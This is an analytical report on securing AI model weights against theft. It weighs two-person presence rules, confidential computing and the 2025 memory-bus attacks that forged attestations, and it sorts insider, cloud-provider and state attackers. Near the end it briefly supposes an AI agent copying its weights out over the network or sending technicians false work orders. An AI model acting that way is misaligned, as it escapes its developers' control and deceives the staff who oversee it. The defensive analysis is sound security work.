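A server that runs a model has to fetch a key and decrypt the weights each time it loads them, even if no one is typing at it. Someone could use a hidden device to try to steal either the key or the weights. The weights are much harder to get out, because they may exceed a trillion bytes and the company may be watching the network. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so a cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of the weights for decades would hardly delay the theft of the key. Someone with the key could then read an encrypted drive or backup.

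One person can plug in a small device within seconds, and it doesn't have to look suspicious. RAND found USB cables on sale for $180 that contain a hidden chip for remote control. Replacing a part inside the case takes longer and is more conspicuous. In both cases, a second person can see that the visitor is adding or changing something, but can't tell by looking whether a cable is genuine. The pair therefore needs a rule that someone must check every part before it goes into a server.

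Inspectors have more time to find a hidden device than to catch someone taking a drive. Even if they recognize the device when they see it, the monthly sweeps that RAND recommends at SL3 could leave it in place for about four weeks, and the weekly inspections at SL5 for up to seven days. Either interval is long enough for the device to record a key. But inspectors can also find a device that two dishonest people planted together, which a presence rule cannot prevent.

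RAND also recommends frequently comparing the software on each machine with a read-only reference copy. This can reveal a program that a visitor installed, but it may miss a device that only listens. RAND's advice to remove or disable unused ports is probably more useful against such a device. A visitor who can't plug something in has to open the machine, which takes longer and is easier to notice.

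### What confidential computing adds

Encryption at rest doesn't protect weights that a server has loaded, because the processor needs them decrypted to run the model. Ordinary servers usually keep them unencrypted in memory too. RAND cites attacks that recover leftover data, including encryption keys, from a machine's memory modules.

Confidential computing tries to close this gap. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the data it places in memory. Even an administrator with full control of the server's software should not be able to read that data. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the protected area can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

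A developer can use attestation to control which machines can decrypt its weights. It sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a machine that proves it is genuine and runs approved code. If attestation also withstood physical attacks, a technician alone with the server would gain little by opening it, and the company would not need a second person to guard against that.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. RAND included it at SL4 despite considering it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also warned that the versions for GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, did not protect against physical attacks.

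### The 2025 attacks on server memory

In October 2025, researchers publicized three attacks on confidential computing. Each used a small device placed on the connection between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data sent over that connection, but the researchers found the encryption was weaker than many users had assumed.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham in Britain developed Battering RAM, a device that works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used forms of confidential computing, on servers with older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven says the device cost less than 50 euros and let the team extract sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. The researchers wrote on their website that it turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It behaves normally until then, so a company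 that checks its machines only at startup could miss it.

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack that only listens to memory traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the team used less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics to extract the key that an Intel machine uses to sign its attestations. Extracting the key took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

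The third attack, *TEE.fail*, extended this work to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Their equipment also cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated, officially trusted Intel machine, and signing keys from a protected environment on an AMD machine.

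With the Intel key, the team could sign false attestations for unprotected machines. They also ran GPU workloads without protection and passed NVIDIA's checks by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

The weakness exists because these processors always encrypt the same data in the same place to the same scrambled result, so someone who watches long enough can learn to recognize particular values. Chuang and colleagues explain that an earlier Intel design for personal computers did not have this weakness but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Chipmakers gave up some protection to raise the limit to one terabyte, and a frontier model needs memory on that scale.

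Chuang and colleagues do not report copying any model weights. They could watch only one of the machine's memory channels at a time, and Intel requires at least 16 for these features. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, so a visitor with only the device could not carry it out. An administrator could, and so could a visitor working with someone who had broken in remotely.

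Estimates of how long it takes also differ. Schneier quotes a report that calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", while a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives 15 minutes. The estimates may cover different steps. Even an attack that took 45 minutes, the time reported for WireTap, would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

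### Forged attestations from another machine

An attacker may not need to tamper with the server that holds the weights. Chuang and colleagues say that a stolen attestation key can sign false statements on any processor. The attacker could therefore buy a compatible server, extract its attestation key in private, and use it to pose as a trusted machine. If the developer releases its decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation, two people in the developer's data center cannot stop the attacker from getting that key.

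Chuang and colleagues recommend restricting access to specific processors that the user knows are in secure places. An attacker would then have to open an approved machine and tamper with its processor, so physical guarding would matter again. A presence rule also depends on the list of approved machines, because without it an attacker can avoid the guarded room.

### How the chipmakers replied

Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption protects against. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. For its newer processors, Intel recommends an additional integrity check that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. After the researchers published TEE.fail, Intel confirmed in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position had not changed. Chuang and colleagues report Intel as saying that no update can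 fix the memory encryption in current processors.

AMD took a similar position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), it says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits several of the Battering RAM researchers. But in December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different attack that requires physical access, though it maintained in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack was out of scope.

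NVIDIA does not appear to have published a comparable notice on TEE.fail.

These replies are reasonable for a product that companies use in guarded buildings. Intel tells customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues note that chipmakers design these server features for data centers whose operators provide physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. An AI company that rents servers could be relying on the chip to protect its weights from the operator's staff, even though the chipmaker relies on the operator to keep attackers away from the chip.

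The forum post likewise concludes that only the data center's physical security protects the attestation keys from a prepared attacker using TEE.fail. It adds that even brief access through an insider would be enough to get them. Locks and guards at the entrance mostly keep outsiders away, so a company that accepts the chipmakers' position needs another way to control the people it lets in, such as a presence rule.

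Guarding the machines is not enough to make confidential computing safe. In 2026, researchers presented an attack called Fabricked, which breaks AMD's protection without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gives a malicious cloud host full access to the protected memory and succeeds every time.

### Where GPUs stand now

NVIDIA has extended its protections since RAND's warning in 2024. Large models run on many GPUs, and the links between them used to be an obvious gap. NVIDIA removed encryption from those links to improve performance in a mode for eight-GPU systems with its H100 and H200 chips. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attack could expose data on the links, though equipment for reading them might be hard to obtain.

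The company's later Blackwell generation encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA says that performance with this protection is up to 98 percent of an unprotected system's. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

Encrypted links make it harder to eavesdrop on traffic between GPUs, but TEE.fail instead exploited the ordinary processor that works alongside the GPUs. NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200 requires a processor with either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and TEE.fail broke both. Better GPU protection does not help much if an attacker can forge the statement that the rest of the machine is trustworthy.

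None of the three attacks read a GPU's own memory, which is a point in NVIDIA's favor. In the GPUs that data centers use for AI, the memory usually sits in the same package as the chip, so an attacker can't insert a device between them as they can with a removable memory module. RAND describes ways of opening chip packages and probing inside them, but thinks that probably only large organizations that carry out physical attacks at scale have the expertise. That would rule out most lone employees, unless a state had trained and equipped them.

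Outsiders cannot easily check how strong the GPU protections are. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together fragmented and incomplete information, and it offers reasoned speculation about the components its experiments could not reach. RAND's warning therefore still seems to apply to the system as a whole, although NVIDIA has fixed one of its clearest weaknesses.

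### What a design that distrusts the operator would need

RAND sets out three conditions for using confidential computing to protect weights:

- The protected area must include defenses against physical attacks.
- It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep that key inside.
- It may run only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and that code may output nothing except the model's response.

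The 2025 attacks show that current server processors don't meet the first condition. An attacker who can forge attestations may also bypass the other two, because the developer can no longer be sure which code is running or where its key has gone.

RAND's SL5 proposal goes further by keeping the weights inside a specialized hardware security module, with a tamperproof enclosure that would protect the module from advanced physical attacks. RAND thinks meeting the existing federal standard for such enclosures may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for guidance.

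RAND knew of no working version of this design in 2024. RAND also didn't resolve how the devices would share weights during training, or whether a company could copy weights from one device to another when it needed more capacity. Until someone solves these problems, a developer that doesn't fully trust its data center operator has to control who touches the machines.

### Would a seal, a sensor or an inspection do as well?

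A company could lock and seal its racks, fit sensors that react when someone opens a machine, or inspect the hardware regularly. These measures don't require the company to pay a second person for every visit or rely on that person staying alert, but each leaves some gaps.

| What the visitor does | Locked or sealed rack | Tamper sensor | Inspection | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a drive | Keeps out people without a key | Raises an alarm at once | Finds the loss afterwards | Can stop it by checking the work order and following the old drive |
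| Leaves a device | Blocks access to ports inside the rack | Detects an opened case, but may miss a swapped cable | Can find the device, perhaps after it has recorded a key | Can stop unapproved parts, but cannot recognize an altered one by sight |
| Tampers with a running machine | Delays the attacker and may leave visible damage | Can erase keys before the attacker finishes | May find nothing if the attacker removes the device | Can see the open case and any unfamiliar equipment |

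The best alternative for a running machine is probably a tamper sensor that automatically erases the keys. It can react within a fraction of a second, while an observer has to notice the problem, understand it and intervene. A seal that only shows someone has opened the rack is much weaker. If the attacker needs only 15 minutes to extract a key, staff who find the broken seal the next morning are too late to stop the theft. They can replace the keys, but they can't recover anything the thief has decrypted.

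Authorized repairs are the difficult case for all the automatic measures. A technician who replaces a memory module has permission to unlock the rack and open the server, and staff will expect the alarm or switch it off. The sensor cannot distinguish a normal module from one with a listening device underneath it. A competent colleague might notice the difference, especially if the technician attaches laboratory equipment of the kind used in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks.

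A company could therefore use seals and sensors while machines are closed and require a second person only when someone opens them. It could narrow the requirement further by shutting a server down and erasing its keys before any repair, so that the technician works on a machine with no readable weights. An inspection before the server returns to service would look for anything left behind. This would suit companies that can take individual servers offline and have enough spare machines to keep the model running.

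### Hardware that arrives already altered

Measures that control visitors don't help if a supplier delivers a compromised machine. Two honest technicians would follow the correct procedure and see nothing wrong, as they would with a tampered software update.

RAND cites Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines. The purchase gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Even perfectly guarded cipher rooms would not have protected those countries' secrets, because foreign intelligence services controlled the machines.

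Inspection before installation is the only one of these measures that might catch such a change. It works best when the inspector can compare the new part with a trustworthy one, but that comparison doesn't help if the manufacturer altered every unit. RAND asks companies at SL4 to audit the code in all their hardware, but says network cards and GPUs are a particularly large gap. At SL5, it wants companies to develop hardware themselves or buy only from suppliers continuously vetted by highly reliable sources, such as the national security community.

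## Which attackers does the rule stop, slow or miss?

A two-person presence rule works best against someone who has permission to enter and needs to be alone with the machines to steal the weights. It does nothing against remote theft, and it fails when both people in the room are part of the theft. The rule therefore covers few kinds of attackers, but they include employees and contractors whom locks and guards are supposed to let in.

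In the verdicts below, the rule "stops" an attacker who can't carry out the plan without deceiving or recruiting a second person. It "slows" an attacker who still has a workable method but needs more time, skill or help. The verdicts assume that the company enforces the rule on every visit and that the second person can understand what the first is doing.

### Intruders posing as staff

An outsider can often talk their way to a server. RAND gives the example of someone who claims to have just been in the room and forgotten something. Others impersonate a client or an employee, or take a real job in cleaning or maintenance, since any contractor allowed into the room can get close enough to attack the server.

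Digital locks and cameras are not reliable barriers either. RAND cites researchers who copied hotel master keys by exploiting a flaw in the lock system, and activists who hacked hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras. An intruder with similar access could switch cameras off or find their blind spots.

Under a two-person presence rule, anyone alone in the server hall is breaking the rule, whatever badge they carry, so staff don't have to judge whether the person's story is true. But there may be no staff around to notice at night, so the door has to enforce the rule by staying locked when only one person tries to enter. An intruder would then need a second badge and probably an accomplice. With such a door, the rule stops a lone impostor, although guards who check identities would provide most of the protection.

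The two-person rule doesn't help against force. RAND describes a break-in at a Chicago data facility, the fourth there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment. A prepared group could overpower two technicians almost as easily as one.

### The guard at Sumitomo Mitsui

Reports of the investigation and trial describe the attempted theft at Sumitomo Mitsui's London office as an inside job, although RAND uses it as an example of impostors and attributes it to attackers posing as overnight janitors. *Gang 'tried to steal £229m from bank'* (Hughes, 2009) reports that a corrupt security guard smuggled Belgian hackers into the building, where they installed hidden software to capture passwords. They returned the following night and tried to transfer £229 million from clients' accounts.

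The guard, Kevin O'Donoghue, was a security supervisor. The detective who led the investigation told The Register (2009) that someone had turned down the sensitivity of the cameras so they didn't record the trading floor. Graham Cluley's *Jail for gang who attempted £229m bank robbery* says O'Donoghue sabotaged the camera system and erased footage. O'Donoghue told a co-worker who asked why the two men were there that they had come for a late-night game of poker.

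A presence rule might have stopped this if it had also applied to the guards. O'Donoghue would have needed to bring a second authorized person into the plot or keep that person away for two nights. But many companies would put a security supervisor like him in charge of enforcing the rule, and he could then have exempted himself. He also had a way to tamper with the evidence. The rule therefore needs to cover whoever controls the doors and cameras, and someone else needs to keep the records.

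The gang failed for reasons that would not protect model weights. According to Finextra's *Two found guilty in £229 million Sumitomo spyware fraud case*, they attempted several transfers of up to £12.5 million each, but "field logging errors" foiled them. iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist* recounts that bank employees then found cut network cables and computers that no longer worked. The gang had to go back into the bank's systems to get any money, which gave the bank another chance to catch them, whereas someone who has copied a model's weights doesn't need to come back.

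### A disgruntled technician

The rule is most useful against a technician who has a grievance and acts alone. This person has a valid badge, knows the building and can find a legitimate reason to open a server. Background checks may have found nothing because the grievance did not exist yet. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights, but a grievance can develop between screenings.

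If the technician has to work beside a competent colleague, most simple methods become risky. They can't pocket a drive, attach an unfamiliar device or spend an extra half hour inside the case without an explanation. They could still wait until the colleague is distracted, but a technician without outside help has few ways to prepare for that, so the rule stops most such attempts.

RAND expects SL3 to withstand disgruntled employees, yet it doesn't ask for supervised access until SL5. At SL3 it relies mainly on restricted software interfaces. These can restrict an engineer who works with the weights through a program, but they do much less about a repair technician, who doesn't need the program. RAND notes that SL3 groups insiders with outside criminals because they cost about the same to defend against, and that the measures each requires only partly overlap. There is a good case for requiring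 a second person during repairs to running machines well before a company attempts SL5.

### A technician working for a foreign service

An intelligence service can make the same technician much more dangerous by supplying a convincing replacement part, rehearsing the visit and waiting months for the right repair. The second person would then see what looks like a normal job done well. The rule slows this attacker but doesn't stop them, because it prevents crude methods and forces the service to find one that works under observation.

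Recruiting an employee is also easier than many people assume, according to RAND. An intelligence service can hide which country it works for and invent an organization with a goal that matches the employee's beliefs. It might tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the project promotes transparency, or tell one who thinks AI is moving too fast that the project will slow it down. Some people will help without understanding that they are doing anything wrong, while others, like Ana Montes, know what they are doing. Cuba recruited her because of her views on US policy in Central America, and she spied for it inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

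An intelligence service can also train people before they apply for a job. RAND points out that employers tend to look for similar qualities in applicants, so a state that does this regularly may already have suitable candidates when it chooses a target. A company targeted by such a state can't assume that the second person is independent of the first.

A state may go to great lengths to get one person inside a secure site. In the Stuxnet operation, according to the Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the attackers set up multiple front companies just to get a mechanic with a USB device into Iran's Natanz nuclear site, and attacked five vendors in preparation.

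Whether a two-person rule could have stopped the attack depends on where the mechanic plugged in the device, which the report does not specify. If the mechanic plugged it into the control systems, a second person enforcing a ban on USB devices could have prevented the attack. If the mechanic infected an engineer's device instead, the engineer could have unknowingly carried the malware to the control systems later, and an honest colleague alongside would have seen nothing unusual. This account rests on one press report of a secret operation, so it is better evidence of what a state might attempt than of exactly what happened.

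If a contractor supplies one member of the pair, the other should work for someone else. A front company that can supply one mechanic can probably supply two, and the people watching each other may then both work for the company that planned the theft.

### A coerced employee

Some employees steal because someone has threatened them. RAND says even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten violence, while states can also make arrests or pressure relatives. Russia, for example, has been accused of trying to force Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

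Attackers often put pressure on an employee gradually. An attacker might first persuade the employee to copy an unimportant file, then threaten to expose them unless they do more. By the time the attacker asks for something involving a server, the employee has something to hide from the colleague in the room.

A presence rule probably hinders an attacker who threatens an employee more than it hinders a willing spy. The employee can truthfully say that nobody is allowed to work on the machines alone, which makes threatening any one person less worthwhile. If the attacker insists, a frightened employee may be less able to act normally in front of a colleague, or may even want to be caught. But the attacker can threaten both members of the pair, or demand something that looks like ordinary work.

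The rule slows coercion but doesn't protect the people who face it. At SL5, RAND asks companies to give physical protection and counterintelligence support to senior officials and to anyone with access to sensitive materials. These measures may matter even more under a presence rule, because an attacker who needs two people has a reason to threaten both.

### Two insiders working together

If both members of the pair want to steal the weights, they can do so without breaking the rule. They enter together, stay together and leave a record of a properly supervised visit. That record may delay the investigation, because staff will first look for visits that broke the rule.

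The rule protects the weights only by forcing a thief to find a partner, which is difficult and dangerous. Once the thief has one, other controls, such as exit searches, device inspections and RAND's SL4 rule on pairs, have to stop the theft. Neither member of the pair can be responsible for the searches or inspections.

### Cloud provider staff

Many AI companies run their models on rented servers, so they depend on people they didn't hire. A cloud provider's technician who has no permission to read a frontier model's weights may still replace a memory module in a machine that is running the model. The technician's manager can schedule the repair, and an executive can order it. RAND's limits on how many people may have access to the weights count only people with permission, so they would not cover most of these cloud employees.

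Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company applies as its models become more capable. Under the May 2025 version, models held to the "ASL-3" security standard were meant to be highly protected against most attempts to steal their weights. The standard covered attackers including organized criminals, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

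Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the policy was unclear about whether those companies' employees counted as insiders. This led to a dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard.

The argument that it probably wasn't has four steps:

- The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at cloud companies.
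- Copies of the weights run in those companies' data centers.
- A team with a senior executive's support could get long periods of physical access to the machines, and could alter the access logs.
- A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running server.

On this view, excluding another company's staff as "insiders" would be a stretch, because the word normally suggests a company's own employees, or at most its contractors. Several of the cloud companies also develop competing AI models, which gives them a possible motive.

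According to the reply, provider employees who can touch the machines but have no authorized access to the weights are in scope, but Anthropic is still highly protected against them because physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read what is on it. Amazon, for instance, says its staff have no way to access customers' data on its Nitro System, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims.

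Another possible reply is that provider staff are insiders and the policy therefore excluded the more dangerous ones. That would clear Anthropic of breaking its policy, but it would also mean the policy offered no assurance about people who can open the machines. The two replies can't both apply to the same technician.

The 2025 attacks on server memory make the critics' fourth step plausible but don't prove it. In their third step, the critics may underestimate how many people would have to keep the secret. A cloud company caught stealing from a customer would risk criminal prosecution and the loss of much of its business, so a technician acting alone or for a foreign intelligence service seems a more likely thief than the company. However, a favorable design review doesn't show that a system would withstand a skilled team with tools and several days alone with a rack.

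Anthropic has since revised the policy and abandoned many of its earlier commitments, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Whether the company broke the 2025 wording is now mostly a historical question. Whether a provider's staff could take the weights is not, and several kinds of public evidence would help to answer it:

- **A count of people.** Anthropic could say which provider employees it treats as insiders, and roughly how many can enter the rooms or log in to the machines. This would settle much of the argument about wording.
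- **Independent records.** It could say whether it receives door logs and camera footage that the provider cannot edit.
- **Conditions for releasing keys.** It could explain whether only specific machines in known locations can obtain the key that decrypts the weights.
- **A physical test.** An outside team could get prolonged access to a production rack, with the provider's help, and try to extract the weights.

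The physical test would be the most informative. If the team succeeded, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic was highly protected. If it failed after a serious attempt, the fourth step of the critics' argument would no longer hold, at least for that type of server. RAND already recommends at SL4 that testers attack the physical security of the site where the weights are stored. Companies have reasons not to publish every detail, but they could publish the test's scope, its result and who carried it out.

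How well a two-person presence rule works depends on who employs the second person. Two technicians from the same data center provider can watch each other, which should stop one of them from stealing for personal reasons. But if their employer has ordered the theft, both have the same instructions. To guard against this, the AI company would need its own representative in the room and records that the provider doesn't control. This is feasible at one dedicated site but expensive for a company whose models run in dozens of ordinary data centers.

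RAND's SL4 rules avoid the problem by barring third parties from any access to the weights or the protected setup. The AI company would then have to do its own repairs, or remove a machine and erase its data before the provider's staff touched it.

### Engineers with remote access

A presence rule misses an engineer who can log in remotely, because they don't need to enter the server hall. This engineer may know more about the weights than any technician in the building, and could expose them without intending to steal anything. RAND cites an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose laptop was stolen with records on 17.5 million veterans and military personnel on it.

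Limits on output are more effective. One of RAND's options at SL3 lets approved researchers run any code near the weights but limits each to about one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. Because a partial copy may be enough, RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's size. Copying a tenth would take one researcher a little over eight years.

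An individual quota is a good defense against one dishonest engineer but a poor one against someone who has broken into the system that manages the accounts, because that attacker can combine many quotas. RAND suggests allowing perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 100 gigabytes in two months, unless the company also limited the total or noticed that everyone was suddenly using their full allowance.

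A company can apply the presence rule to engineers by requiring them to work at the machines in person, as RAND recommends for SL5, but the ban on remote access then provides most of the protection.

### Remote criminals and states

The rule also doesn't stop criminals who use stolen passwords or unpatched software. Prompt updates and hardware security keys, physical devices that staff need to log in, matter far more against them. The Sumitomo case shows that criminals sometimes enter buildings when the reward is large enough, and the conclusions about impostors and corrupt employees then apply to them.

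A state service working remotely is harder to keep out, because it may know of several unfixed flaws. RAND therefore calls for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the others. A presence rule can't count as one of those layers against remote theft, because it would do nothing on its own to prevent it.

States can also use the people in the room without recruiting them. RAND describes an attacker who deliberately disrupts an important service, expecting staff to bypass their own defenses to restore it quickly. Staff might, for example, connect a debugging device to a system that should stay isolated. Two honest technicians could easily agree that the emergency justified it, and the second signature in the logbook would make the decision look more responsible than it was. RAND's SL5 rule prohibits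 breaching a security policy even when the system is down.

### Suppliers, governments and AI agents

The rule misses a supplier who ships altered equipment, because two honest people following the rule will still install it. Equipment other than servers can also let attackers in. In the breach of the US retailer Target, which exposed the financial information of 110 million customers, attackers got into the network through the heating and cooling system. A company can escort the contractor who services its air conditioning and still be exposed if the system's controller is connected to the wrong network.

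A government with power over the site can override the rule. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Governments can also use the law. RAND mentions Carnivore, a tool that the FBI used to monitor internet traffic with court authorization. Involving a second employee might make a government demand slightly harder to keep secret, but it gives neither employee the right to refuse a lawful order. RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. The decisions that help are made earlier, when a company chooses where to put its weights, who holds the keys, and in which country.

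If an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, tries to copy weights over the network, nobody in the server hall can intervene. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face might have tried this if they had had a different goal. One of RAND's SL4 tests suits this threat unusually well. The AI company places a program beside the weights, and the program continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet. If it gets out, an agent probably could too.

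An AI agent that needs something done by hand, such as reconnecting a cable, could try sending technicians a false work order. Two people who receive the same convincing order may both follow it, so they would need to confirm unusual requests through a channel the agent can't reach.

### The verdicts together

The last column lists the controls that matter most where the rule is weak, or that support it where it works.

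| Attacker | Route to the weights | Effect of the rule | Control that does the work instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder posing as staff | False identity or copied badge | Stops one person if the door enforces it | Guards and identity checks |
| Disgruntled technician | Authorized repair | Stops most attempts | Encrypted drives and exit searches, as support |
| Technician recruited by a foreign service | Prepared part or hidden device | Slows | Checks on parts and regular device inspections |
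| Coerced employee | Ordinary access, under threat | Slows | Protection and support for staff |
| Two colluding insiders | A visit that complies with the rule | Misses, once they have found each other | Further approval for entry, independent searches |
| Cloud technician acting alone | Routine maintenance | Stops most attempts | Erasing data before repairs, as support |
| Cloud provider acting as a company | Staff under orders | Misses if the provider employs both people | The AI company's own observer and records |
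| Engineer with remote access | Valid account | Misses | Output limits and restricted interfaces |
| Remote criminal group | Stolen passwords, unpatched software | Misses | Prompt updates and hardware security keys |
| Remote state service | Unknown flaws, staged emergencies | Misses | Isolated networks and independent layers of security |
| Supplier of altered equipment | Normal delivery and installation | Misses | Vetting suppliers and auditing hardware |
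| Government with power over the site | Legal order or armed force | Misses | Choice of location and of who holds the keys |
| AI agent | The network, or false work orders | Misses | Continual tests of isolation, separate confirmation of orders |

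## Will the second person notice or object?

The verdicts on each attacker are based on the assumption that the second person pays attention, understands the work and has no part in the theft. Real partners often fall short of this. Hospitals have had nurses check one another's work for decades, but researchers have found only weak evidence that this reduces mistakes. Guards at a nuclear weapons site have ignored alarms, and a prime minister's bodyguards have conspired to kill her. A second person may still deter many thieves, but how much the rule helps a company depends on how it chooses the pair and what it asks the second person to do.

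### Why more people can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials rushed to add guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length.

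One risk is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables several supposedly independent parts. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Similarly, an extra guard may be a thief. A two-person rule carries this risk because the company must authorize more people to enter. If each technician has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, doubling the staff from 10 to 20 raises the chance of having at least one corrupt technician from 9.6 to 18.2 percent. The company is better off only if the rule actually prevents people from acting alone.

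Sagan describes another problem, "social shirking", in which people tend to check less carefully when they know that someone else is also checking. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the mistake, but he offers no test of this.

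People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber seals in a critical booster joint. Managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their objection to a launch in very cold weather after an official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle exploded. Others blame pressure to launch, or a culture that had gradually come to accept the risk. An AI company could make a similar mistake by relaxing exit searches, or letting technicians open running servers more often, because two people would be there.

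Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied that nobody had public data on how strong these effects were. He showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) how much the result depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards have no effectiveness at all. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current value, the group soon becomes almost 100 percent effective and stays there. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated the problem in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error, but a simulation can't supply the missing data.

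A presence rule usually adds only one person, and even Sagan's pessimistic figures favor doing so. In his figures, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, but shirking reduces each of two guards to 60 percent. If the two miss attacks independently, both will miss the same attack 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair is 84 percent effective. Under Bunn's milder assumption, the pair is 92 percent effective. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that shirking alone is unlikely to make a second person useless. The bigger danger is that the two will tend to miss the same attacks.

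### Boredom and false alarms

The second person at a server repair has little to do for long periods, and bored people find other ways to pass the time. *Human Fallibility* (Dumas, 2023) describes guards at a US Army depot who played poker on the night shift while arsonists burned down an old railroad station inside the depot. More than one guard was on duty, but the same game distracted them.

People can also learn from experience to ignore warnings. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking them had not worked for months.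 Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

A technician who has watched hundreds of honest repairs may react the same way to an unfamiliar tool or an extra cable, because almost every odd thing they have seen at work will have had an innocent explanation.

Staff may also stop following the rule when it slows them down. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who defeat security measures, for example by propping open a locked door, because they want to get the job done. Bunn and Sagan mention a Russian nuclear facility where a security door was propped open on the day American auditors came to inspect. Under a presence rule, the second person might similarly step out to fetch a part, or sign the log and return to other work.

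### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Hospitals provide the best measurements of how well a second person catches errors. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a "primed" check, one nurse says what the answer should be, and the other may simply confirm it.

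At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did one for only 36 of them (1 percent). They did a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

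These mandatory checks made no measurable difference. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a moderate benefit is possible. The result also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because the nurses rarely did them.

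Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. For medicines that didn't require a second nurse, nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when they did. Nurses may pay more attention when they have a reason to want help. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with, in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

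In simulations, researchers can plant mistakes and see who finds them, which is closer to the problem of a dishonest technician. In one randomized trial with emergency and intensive care nurses, 7 of 21 pairs required to double-check noticed the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. Double-checks may fail more often in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that the double-check could have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the error.

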